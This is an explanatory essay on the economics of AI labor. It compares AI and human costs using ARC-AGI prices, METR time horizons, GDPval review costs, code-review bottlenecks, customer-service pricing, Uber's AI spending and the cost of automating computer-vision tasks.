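The cost of running the same system can vary even when prices don't change. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a cost of $38.99 a puzzle in ARC Prize's official test and $19.69 in its own test. It suggests that failed calls to OpenAI's overloaded service caused the difference, and treats the lower figure as the better measure of the computing needed. The lower figure may be right for a forecast, but anyone who used the system under the conditions of the official test would have paid $38.99 a puzzle.

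Prices also change after a test. At the costs on ARC Prize's leaderboard, BDH-CQ was 57 times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna on a low setting. But OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80 percent, and the *BDH-CQ* paper calculates that the lead was only 11-fold at the new price. Repricing old results keeps a leaderboard useful to buyers but erases the record of what a capability cost when it first appeared. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, handles this better by saving dated prices for each model and keeping the earlier ones. Publishing token counts as well lets readers reprice results themselves, which is how o3's three costs can be reconstructed.

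### When the question is danger

A tester checking whether a model is dangerous has good reason to ignore what a human would charge for the same task. Suppose a model can break into a bank's network in one attempt out of 200, at $50 an attempt. A success costs $10,000 on average, which is cheap for a criminal who expects to steal a million. A test that stops after ten attempts would miss the ability 95 percent of the time. The relevant limit on test spending is what an attacker would spend, and a government might spend far more than a thief.

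The other reason is that expensive abilities can become cheap quickly. In December 2024, o3's low setting cost $20 or more a puzzle. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of o3's score for 49 cents a puzzle. If the puzzles had been steps in making a weapon, a test with a limit of $5 a puzzle would have given no warning.

A test with no spending cap has no natural end, because the tester can always pay for more attempts. A single maximum score also doesn't show whether a danger costs $100 or $10 million. Reporting the success rate at several budgets, up to the most a plausible attacker would spend, avoids both problems. Employers can use the same results by looking at the budgets that matter to them.

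## Whether longer AI tasks cost more relative to human labor

METR's measurements show exponential growth in the length of task that AI agents can complete. Agents use more computing on longer tasks, but people also charge more for longer jobs. Agents become more expensive relative to human labor if their costs grow faster than the length of the tasks.

Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $12 and a person does it for $120, a cost ratio of 0.1, and the agent's time horizon triples every year. If its cost per task also triples every year, the ratio stays at 0.1. If its cost grows tenfold each year instead, a three-hour task costs $120 after one year, compared with $360 for a person. After two years, the agent can do a nine-hour task, but it costs $1,200, compared with $1,080 for a person.

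### Ord's hourly costs

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, raised this possibility in December 2025. METR's total bills couldn't settle it. METR wants to know the best a model can do at any cost, so it runs each model until the results stop improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows the time horizon each model reaches as its spending limit per task rises, which gives an hourly cost:

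*hourly cost = spending limit per task ÷ time horizon reached within that limit*

The hourly cost is based on the hours a skilled person would need, not the hours the agent runs. Ord calls the point where this cost is lowest the model's "sweet spot". Before that point, spending 10 percent more extends the horizon by more than 10 percent, and after it by less. Both axes of METR's chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a diagonal line, and the sweet spot is where the lowest-cost line that reaches the model's curve touches it. At the "saturation point", further along the curve, spending 10 percent more extends the horizon by only about 1 percent.

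A human engineer on the chart costs $120 an hour. The models' lowest hourly rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, but the models were much more expensive near the limits of their abilities. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its spending limit per task had to rise from about $10 to $240. The additional 75 minutes therefore cost $184 an hour, more than the engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, so a task that it fails half the time needs a spending limit of $525.

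Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and concluded that real use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord compared their costs with their horizons, not their release dates. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models also seemed to be estimates based on an older model, o1, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. If o3 actually cost a fifth as much, its hourly cost would be $70 instead of $350, well below the human cost.

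### A reply based on individual runs

A 2026 reply to Ord on the web forum LessWrong used METR's raw data to estimate the cost of each run. For each model, it looked at completed tasks close in length to the model's time horizon (roughly 95 to 155 minutes for a two-hour horizon). The median ratio of AI cost to human cost for frontier models was about 3 percent, or $3.60 an hour compared with $120 for a person. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and among the tasks a model completed, the longer ones had lower ratios.

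The reply also calculated how fast time horizons would have grown if buyers had refused to pay more than a set fraction of the human cost. Only successes within that limit count, so if an agent completes 60 percent of tasks of a certain length and 90 percent of those successes are cheap enough, 54 percent of the tasks count. The affordable time horizon is the longest task length at which at least half count. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both without a limit and with limits as low as 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 for a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour.

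A limit like this excludes some models and shortens the horizon of the others. But if it doesn't slow the horizon's growth, it causes only a fixed delay. If the limit halves the horizon, and the horizon doubles every three months with or without the limit, affordable AI stays three months behind the best AI. Ord expected the gap to keep growing.

### Why the two methods disagree

A hypothetical example shows how METR's data can support both results. Suppose an agent spends exactly $3 per hour of human task time on every task it completes. Its test has equal numbers of tasks that take a person 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The agent completes 80, 65, 50, 35 and 20 percent of them, respectively, so its time horizon is two hours. The tester then sets a spending limit per task and counts any run that would exceed it as a failure. The horizons in the table come from fitting a logistic curve to the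 results, as METR does.

| Spending limit per task | Longest task it pays for | Time horizon | Limit ÷ horizon | Actual cost of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1 hour | 57 minutes | $3.13 an hour | $3 an hour |
| $6 | 2 hours | 80 minutes | $4.50 an hour | $3 an hour |
| $12 | 4 hours | 102 minutes | $7.09 an hour | $3 an hour |
| $24 | 8 hours | 120 minutes | $12 an hour | $3 an hour |

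Ord's method makes the hourly cost appear to quadruple, even though every success costs $3 an hour. The agent needs $24 to complete an eight-hour task, so under any lower spending limit its eight-hour successes become failures. Those failures pull down the fitted curve and shorten the horizon, so the agent reaches its full two-hour horizon only if the limit is at least $24. Ord's method divides that $24 by two hours, which gives $12 an hour.

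The same thing happened with GPT-5. According to the LessWrong reply, it completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the growth in its horizon came from successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. Across the models in the reply, a version of Ord's method gave between $5 and $59 an hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median cost of successes near the horizon. An error that varies so much between models can easily create or hide a trend. The highest figure, $59, is less than half the human rate, so at the reply's newer prices, none of these models is as expensive as a person under Ord's approach.

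METR's chart can also understate what an agent could do on a smaller budget, because it shows only what the agent had finished by the time its spending reached each amount. An agent that submits its work only when its budget is nearly gone appears to accomplish nothing at any smaller budget, even if it could have done the work for less by trying to save money. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this point to Ord in February 2026, and Ord accepted it.

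Their exchange was about Greenblatt's (2026) post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which separates two reasons for rising costs. If an agent used to cost $5 on a one-hour task and now costs $10 on a two-hour task, it is doing more work, but the ratio of its cost to a person's is the same. If the two-hour task costs $40, the ratio has quadrupled, and it can't quadruple many times before the agent costs more than a person. Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 mostly came from doing larger tasks at a similar ratio, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show that it describes what happened.

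A review of capability measures by METR (2026) offers some evidence for Greenblatt's view. It quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models did better mainly because they could do more tasks and were more reliable, not because they were more efficient. That is consistent with new models extending the range of tasks AI can do at a similar fraction of the human cost. Ord was probably right that the total cost of the longest tasks is rising, and the reply agrees. But the claim that the hourly cost is rising exponentially no longer has much support.

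### How well the 3 percent figure holds up

The figure counts only successful runs, but a buyer also pays for failures, which can be expensive when the spending limit is high. The invented agent completes a two-hour task for $6 half the time. If its failed runs continue until they hit the $24 limit, each success costs $30 on average, or $15 an hour, which is more than Ord's method gives. If the buyer stops every run at $6, each success costs $12, or $6 an hour.

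Including failures in the reply's calculations changed the ratios little for most models, but raised them for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed tasks were expensive. Failures are also expensive for some newer agents. In the test of long computer tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra's failed runs cost more than six times as much as its successful ones. If successes cost 3 percent of the human cost and failures 18 percent, an agent that succeeds half the time costs an average of 10.5 percent per attempt. That is still a good price for an even chance of avoiding the human cost, provided the buyer can recognize a failure.

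The tasks AI completes may also be the ones it can do cheaply. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 3 percent figure doesn't include what it would cost to get an AI to do the tasks it always fails, if any amount of money would be enough. The reply acknowledges this selection effect and reports a check on tasks at each model's 80 percent horizon, where most attempts succeed. The ratios stayed well below 1, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive.

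Token costs are also approximate, but the errors probably make the AI look too expensive. METR's data gives only a total token count for most runs, so the reply multiplied that total by the simple average of the input and output prices. Agents mostly process input, which is cheaper than output. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the simple average is $9, but a run with 90 percent input costs $4.20 per million, before any discount for cached text. The reply also took its prices from OpenRouter, which resells access to models and listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's price.

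The human cost is uncertain too. METR's contractors are skilled but new to each project, so someone who already knows the code would finish sooner and cost less. Most human times for the longest tasks are estimates, since METR (2026) had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks in its enlarged set that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error of that size in the human cost would put the cost ratio between 1.3 and 7 percent, still far below 100 percent.

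The flat trend in the cost ratio is less certain than its low level. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. If equally hard tasks need about the same computing, a 30-minute task costs ten times as much as a three-minute task when a person does it, but hardly more when AI does it. The ratio of AI cost to human cost would then fall by about 90 percent without any improvement in AI efficiency. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so models with horizons of an hour or more are a better test of whether the ratio is rising.

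### Newer models and less tidy work

Ord's analysis and the LessWrong reply both cover models that are now old. When METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check covers the horizons but not the cost of the runs.

METR (2026) defines an AI agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR measured the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that speeding up the training by 1 percent takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500.

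METR gave each agent about $10,000 to improve on a training-speed record from March 2026. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent faster, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. People would have charged about $3,750 for Opus 4.8's improvement, so its full run cost more than two and a half times as much. However, the human figure covers only labor, while experiments on rented chips made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a more economical setup would cost much less but wouldn't change the expenditure horizons dramatically.

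These results resemble Ord's curves more than the reply's 3 percent because a time-horizon task ends when the agent solves it, whereas an agent in the speedrun can always try to save another second and can keep spending after it has used up its good ideas. METR explains this with a model of apple picking, in which agents quickly pick the low apples but can't reach the rest, so running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. The test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which were already available when The Decoder reported on it, and newer agents may do better.

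The time-horizon tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of METR-style horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimated benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark figures are converted from another capability index, so the exact multiples are doubtful, but even a much smaller gap would matter.

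Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on benchmark tasks that take a person 6.6 hours, but on real work it reaches 80 percent only on tasks that take a person 12 minutes. Under the simplest log-logistic curve, it would succeed on about 11 percent of real tasks that take 6.6 hours. If each attempt cost 3 percent of what a person costs, each success would cost about 28 percent. The buyer would also have to find the one good result among about nine, and real work seldom comes with a program that can check results for free.

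Actual spending also suggests that 3 percent is too low for everyday use. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At $120 an hour, that would pay 24 engineers for an eight-hour day. If the agents cost 3 percent of what people do, a researcher spending that much would be getting the work of about 800 engineers. More likely, the ratio is higher on real research, or much of the money goes to failed attempts and work that nobody would have hired a person to do.

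## Adding the cost of checking, errors and rework

Most of the calculations so far leave out the buyer's cost of recognizing a bad result. That cost is close to zero for a grid puzzle or a program with good tests, but somebody has to read a legal memo before it goes to a client. The reader's time often costs more than the computing that produced the memo.

Suppose a buyer tries the AI once, has a person check the result, and pays a person to do the whole task if the result fails the check. Call the cost of the attempt *c*, the cost of the review *v*, the chance that the result passes *p* and the human cost *H*. The expected cost is *c + v + (1 − p) × H*, which is less than *H* when

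*c + v < p × H*

If an AI attempt costs $2, reviewing it costs $15 and having a person do the task costs $100, the AI is worth trying when it succeeds more than 17 percent of the time. Most of that threshold comes from the cost of review. Making computing free would lower the threshold only to 15 percent, while halving the cost of review would lower it to 9.5 percent.

As before, retrying until a result passes saves more than a single try if each attempt has an independent chance of success. At a 60 percent success rate, retrying costs *(c + v) ÷ p*, or about $28, compared with $57 for a single try with a human backup.

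### Errors that the reviewer misses

Some bad results pass the check. If a share *e* of all attempts pass despite a serious error, and each such error costs *L* on average, the condition becomes

*c + v + e × L < p × H*

At a 60 percent success rate, trying the AI on the $100 task saves $43. But if one attempt in 100 contains a serious error that the reviewer misses, and each of these errors costs the company $5,000, the expected loss is $50 per attempt. The AI is then $7 more expensive than the person. A model with the same success rate on both tasks can therefore be worth using for a first draft of an advertisement but not for a tax return.

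Rare errors are hard to see in a trial. If an error occurs once in 100 attempts, a buyer who tests the AI on 50 tasks has a 60 percent chance of not seeing it.

People make serious errors too. The AI replaces the person's work in 60 percent of cases here, so if the person would also make a $5,000 error once in 100 tasks, using the AI avoids $30 of expected losses per task, which makes it cheaper than the person again, by $23. Even if the person never made such errors, adding a second $15 review that caught 80 percent of the AI's missed errors would also make the AI cheaper, by about $17.

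### OpenAI's comparison with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, applied the first inequality to professional work. It used 220 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on an experienced professional's real work. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, which costs $361 at the median wages for those occupations. Checking a model's result took an expert 109 minutes, or $86.

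Other experts then compared the model's result with the human one without being told which was which. The calculation assumes that an expert redoes the task whenever the reviewers prefer the human result. The computing costs and totals below follow from the paper's averages.

| Model | Share of results that win | Computing per attempt | One try, then an expert | Retry until a result wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
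| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert when only computing was counted, but 15 percent cheaper once the costs of review and rework after one try were included. A model needed to win about 24 percent of the time to save money. GPT-4o won less often than that, so it made the work more expensive even though its attempts cost seven cents each.

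All four models are now old. A better model wins more often, but the expert still has to read the result. At these review times, even a model that always won would cost about $87 a task, roughly a quarter of what the expert costs alone. Saving more would require checking faster or leaving some results unchecked.

Employers may not need to redo every result that loses to an expert's, because a worse result can still be usable. Experts rated only about 29 percent of GPT-5's losing results as bad or catastrophic. If an employer redid only those, the cost of one try would fall from $307 to about $151. Employers often check people's work too. If the expert's result also needed an $86 review, a model would have to win only 19 percent of the time to save money.

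Other omissions favor the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues don't count the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which were about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing results, or nearly 2 percent of all its results. If reviewers missed one in five of these, an average loss of about $15,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 GPT-5 saves per task. The tasks also came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut these to 42 percent of their length. An employer may therefore have to pay someone to write down what an experienced employee already knows.

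In practice, an expert will often correct a flawed result instead of starting again. In the $100 example, if a person could fix any failed result for $40, using the AI would cost $57 even if every result needed fixing. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses records of how long an expert took alone and how long an expert took with AI on the same 220 tasks. The time with AI includes prompting, waiting, review and correction.

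### When reviewers can't keep up

The formula assumes a fixed price for review, but review costs more when reviewers are already busy. If an hour of review costs $120 in pay but delays other work worth $300, the company should count the cost as $300.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company that ran short of reviewers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main code. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

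The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled and people responded by checking less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

In the formula's terms, the company lowered *v* and risked a higher *e*. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals don't capture every defect, or code that becomes harder to maintain, so the full cost of the missed errors is unknown. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review than comparable changes by the same developer.

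Automated reviewers also make errors. Uber chooses a model for this job by testing candidates on real pull requests with known bugs, according to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026). The test measures missed bugs, which add to the expected loss, and false alarms, which add to the cost of review because an engineer has to look into them.

At the company in the study by He and colleagues, spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. At that rate, about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests would be due to AI, at $61 of AI spending each. That equals about half an hour of work by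 an engineer who costs $120 an hour, but it doesn't include review time. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and the company was an unusually favorable case, with no limits on AI spending.

### From code to released software

A merged change isn't necessarily something a customer can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer a year earlier. Those who used every type of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

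The cost per result therefore depends on which results are counted. Suppose a developer used to make 100 commits and 10 releases in a quarter, and $3,000 of AI raises this to 280 commits and 13 releases. The AI costs about $17 per extra commit but $1,000 per extra release. An employer who wants finished software should use the cost per release, which may still be a good price if a release used to take $6,000 of the developer's time.

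Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the two have equal weight, a simple version of their model is

*output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × N^−3)^(−1 ÷ 3)*

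Here *A* is the amount of code and *N* is human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. Without more human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are illustrative, but the gain has a ceiling under any weights as long as people still have to do part of the work.

The study also tracked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, where AI could be more valuable.

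### Paying per resolution in customer service

Some suppliers of customer service AI charge for results, so they bear part of the cost of failure. In 2023, the software company Intercom began charging 99 cents for each conversation that its chatbot, Fin, resolved. Salesforce, by contrast, launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the AI resolved it.

Suppose an employee costs $30 an hour with overheads and handles five conversations an hour, so each conversation costs $6. An AI that costs $2 per conversation is worth using if it resolves more than a third of them. At a call center abroad where employees handle conversations for $1.60 each, the $2 AI is not worth using even if it resolves every one. If the AI instead costs 99 cents per resolution, it is cheaper than the employee in both places, and its success rate affects only how much the company saves.

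Under this pricing, the company using the chatbot still bears the cost of errors. Usually nobody checks a chatbot's answer before the customer reads it, so review costs almost nothing but every mistake reaches the customer. Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which can include people who gave up. If 5 percent of resolved conversations go badly and each costs the company $20 in repeat contacts and lost business, errors add an average of $1 per resolution, bringing the total to $1.99. That is about a third of the $6 human cost but more than the $1.60 human cost.

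### How usage responds to price

If computing is a small part of the full cost, making it slightly cheaper shouldn't change usage much. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 examined a million records from businesses that pay for its Claude models by the token. Businesses used Claude more for the more expensive tasks. Computer and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks but made up 44 percent of usage. But among otherwise similar tasks, a 1 percent higher cost went with 0.29 percent less usage.

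Anthropic concluded that other factors matter more than price, such as what the model can do and how easily a business can give it the necessary information. This is plausible, but 0.29 percent may be a larger response than it seems. In the example with $2 of computing and $15 of review, a 10 percent cut in the price of computing lowers the combined cost by only 1.2 percent. A 3 percent rise in usage would be quite a strong response to that change. Many of the businesses had automated their tasks, though, so they may have spent much less on review than in this example.

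Anthropic called its result preliminary. The analysis compares different tasks in one month and doesn't show what happens when prices change. It also leaves out tasks that businesses considered too expensive to try, the ones a price cut could make worthwhile.

Usage has grown much faster than the 0.29 figure would suggest. The consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number consumed grew by 450 percent, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). These figures imply that total spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level. On Anthropic's estimate, halving the price would raise usage by only about 22 percent, so most of the growth probably came from better models and new uses.

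### AI bills above budgets and salaries

In 2026, news stories cited several companies' AI bills as evidence that AI costs more than people. One example began with a remark to Axios by Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro about one team's computing costs. The remark included no figures or description of what the computing was for. Two days later, Fortune (2026) cited it as a sign that AI was costing companies more than their employees. Tech Brew (2026) then used it in an article suggesting that human labor may be cheaper than the technology meant to replace it.

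Catanzaro leads research on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reported earlier in April that the company's researchers were short of AI chips. A team like this probably uses most of its computing to train and test models, work that people couldn't do by hand at any wage. Catanzaro's remark is therefore weak evidence about the cost of using AI to replace an employee.

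Tech Brew also mentioned a Claude bill of $113,000 a month. Whether a bill that size saves money depends on what the same work would have cost with human staff. It would save $187,000 if it paid for 50,000 customer conversations that would have cost $6 each with staff, but it would lose $53,000 if it paid for 500 software fixes that an engineer would have made for $120 each.

The Uber story began with The Information's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (2026), an interview in which Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had used up its AI budget for the year within a few months. That shows Uber underestimated its spending, not that AI cost more per task than an engineer. Uber had also encouraged employees to use AI as much as possible and ranked them by usage, which rewards spending even when it produces nothing useful.

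Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, raised a more serious doubt when he said it was hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for consumers, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. Extra work that has little value can waste money even when each task costs less than paying a person to do it.

Medisetty's account of Uber's costs breaks the bill into six parts:

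*total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token*

The first two parts measure how much people use AI, and multiplying the other four gives the cost of a session. Uber's weekly users grew sevenfold between February and August 2026. If nothing else had changed, the bill would also have grown sevenfold, while the cost of each session stayed the same.

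Uber's total AI spending has been roughly stable since April. For one model that Uber tracked throughout, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34 percent from its peak, and the cost per session fell by 52 percent from its June peak. Among other changes, Uber limited how much text a session carries forward and stored that text for longer to reuse it at a discount. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports the stable spending alongside a 9.4-fold rise in weekly requests, but that rise is measured from February, so combining the two would exaggerate how much cheaper each request became.

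Uber also limits spending on AI. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of a $1,500 monthly cap per employee, while Medisetty describes spending tiers that a manager can raise. At $120 an hour, $1,500 of AI has to save an engineer 12.5 hours a month to pay for itself, after subtracting the time spent checking its work. A lower cost per session doesn't prove that AI saves that much time, because the session may still fail. Uber also tracks the cost per merged pull request and how often engineers reverse those changes, which is much closer to what's needed to compare AI with an engineer.

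## Spreading development costs over enough work

Uber pays for the tokens its coding tools use, and the companies that built the models recover their development costs from all their customers. A business that needs its own system can spread the cost of building it only over its own work. The minimum viable scale is the amount of work at which a system's average cost, fixed costs included, equals the human cost. Solving the earlier cost inequality for the number of tasks gives

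*minimum viable scale = fixed cost ÷ (human cost per task − running cost per task)*

In the complaints clerk example, the fixed cost is $50,000, and each complaint costs $12 to handle with AI and $20 with a human. The company breaks even at 6,250 complaints. If the AI's running cost were $19 per complaint, the company would need 50,000 complaints. At $20 or more, it would never recover the fixed cost.

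### A bakery that is too small

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. Its example is a small bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients makes up about 6 percent of their work, which costs the bakery about $14,000 a year. A camera and a model trained to recognize spoiled food could in principle take over the checking.

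The study estimates that a vision system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Even if the bakery got the system for free, maintaining it would cost 17 times what it saved.

On the same figures, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to reach the minimum viable scale, not counting any spending on data or training. The study assumes that a system lasts five years and discounts future costs and savings by 5 percent a year, so saving $1 a year for five years is worth about $4.55 today. On this basis, engineering costs $2.87 million over the system's life. One baker's ingredient checks cost about $13,100 over the same period, and the computing to replace them costs about $200, so the system saves about $12,900 per baker.

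### Pricing 414 tasks

To extend this comparison to the whole economy, Svanberg and colleagues started with a US Department of Labor database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. They picked 414 that computer vision could do, such as inspecting products for damage. They excluded tasks like driving, which also need a lot of other technology.

They then surveyed people familiar with each task and asked for the highest error rate a worker could have and still be considered qualified. For 33 tasks, they found nobody to ask and used the average accuracy required for the others, 92 percent. The required accuracy matters because the number of labeled images needed to train a system rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

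| Part of the cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Building the system | $1,765,000 for a six-month project |
| Maintenance | $242,840 a year |
| Data | Up to about $21 per labeled image, depending on the task |
| Training and yearly retraining | 34 cents for an hour on a rented chip, falling 22 percent a year |
| Running the system | At most one hour of chip time per hour of human work |

Finally, they compared the five-year total with what each firm would pay its workers for the same task, including benefits. Nobody publishes how many workers in each firm do each task, so they estimated the number from firm size, assuming that a firm with one site has about ten occupations of equal size. A bakery with 2,200 employees would have about 220 bakers.

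Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of all pay in US businesses outside farming, and only 23 percent of that pay went to tasks worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even a firm the size of Walmart would find about 15 percent of its vision tasks too small to automate. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, explains in Stackpole's *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* that usually too few workers do any one task to justify the cost of a system.

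The weakest input is the engineering cost. It comes from a single IBM project, which used AI to forecast demand rather than interpret images, and the study applies it to every task. Six IBM engineers, each costing $40,000 a month, account for more than 80 percent of the building cost. The study therefore tests a "bare-bones" version with two cheaper engineers, free data and free computing, which costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. Under these assumptions, the share of vision work worth automating rises from 23 percent to 49 percent, and the bakery would need about 55 bakers instead of 220 to justify the system. The 23 percent figure could easily be too low, but about half of vision work would not be worth automating for individual firms even under these generous assumptions.

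### Falling costs and shared systems

The share of vision work worth automating rises slowly as systems get cheaper. In the study's simulations, it reaches half by 2026 if the whole cost of a system halves every year from 2022, but it is still below half in 2042 if that cost falls by 10 percent a year. Both results are consistent with a gain of roughly seven percentage points each time the cost halves.

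The gain is small because vision tasks vary so much in value. The most a system could cost and still be worth deploying ranges from less than $1,000 for some tasks to more than $100 million for others. Each halving of the cost makes only a few more tasks worth automating, because they don't cluster near the break-even point the way many farms did with the reaper.

The total cost also falls more slowly than the price of computing, because most of it is engineers' pay. AI that writes software could reduce the engineering cost, but the study found that even an 80 percent cut would raise the share to no more than 33 percent.

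Sharing a system between firms has a much larger effect. If a single system did each task for the whole country, 88 percent of vision work would be worth automating at the same costs. Most of the gain comes from sharing within an industry. A supplier could reach the minimum viable scale of 220 bakers by signing up 45 bakeries with five bakers each.

But the supplier also has to spend money on finding customers. Svanberg and colleagues cite a success rate of about 20 percent for sales of business technology. If each sales attempt costs $5,000, the supplier spends an average of $25,000 to sign up each bakery. The system saves a bakery about $64,000 over five years, so about $39,000 is left to pay for development, and the supplier needs 73 bakeries instead of 45. If selling and installation cost more than $64,000 per bakery, the supplier could not recover its development costs with any number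 of customers, because it would have to pay for selling and installation again with each one.

Tasks that look alike may also need different systems. The Labor Department's database groups X-rays and ultrasound scans together, but a model that finds broken bones may be useless for finding tumors. Firms may also refuse to share the images needed for training. The 88 percent figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

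### Stopping at partial automation

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm automates either all of a task or none of it. In a March 2026 study from the same group, Li and colleagues assumed that the firm can choose how accurate a system to build and have people do the rest.

To measure what accuracy costs, Li and colleagues trained image-recognition models under 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty. Each increase in data or model size helped less than the last. In one comparison, a larger system uses four times as much data and 100 times as much training compute as a smaller one. This raises the share of labor replaced only from 80 to 91 percent when the system chooses between two categories, such as defective or not, but from 35 to 75 percent when it chooses among 500.

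These shares come from a formula that converts accuracy into labor saved. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that can be counted in yes-or-no questions. Choosing among eight equally likely categories takes three questions. People make mistakes, so some uncertainty is left even after a competent worker has finished. The formula is

*share of labor replaced = (starting uncertainty − uncertainty left by the AI) ÷ (starting uncertainty − uncertainty left by a worker)*

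with a maximum of 100 percent. Suppose an inspector sorts parts into eight categories and leaves an average uncertainty of 0.2 questions. If the AI leaves 0.9, it has done 2.1 questions' worth of work out of 2.8, and the formula counts 75 percent of the inspector's time as saved.

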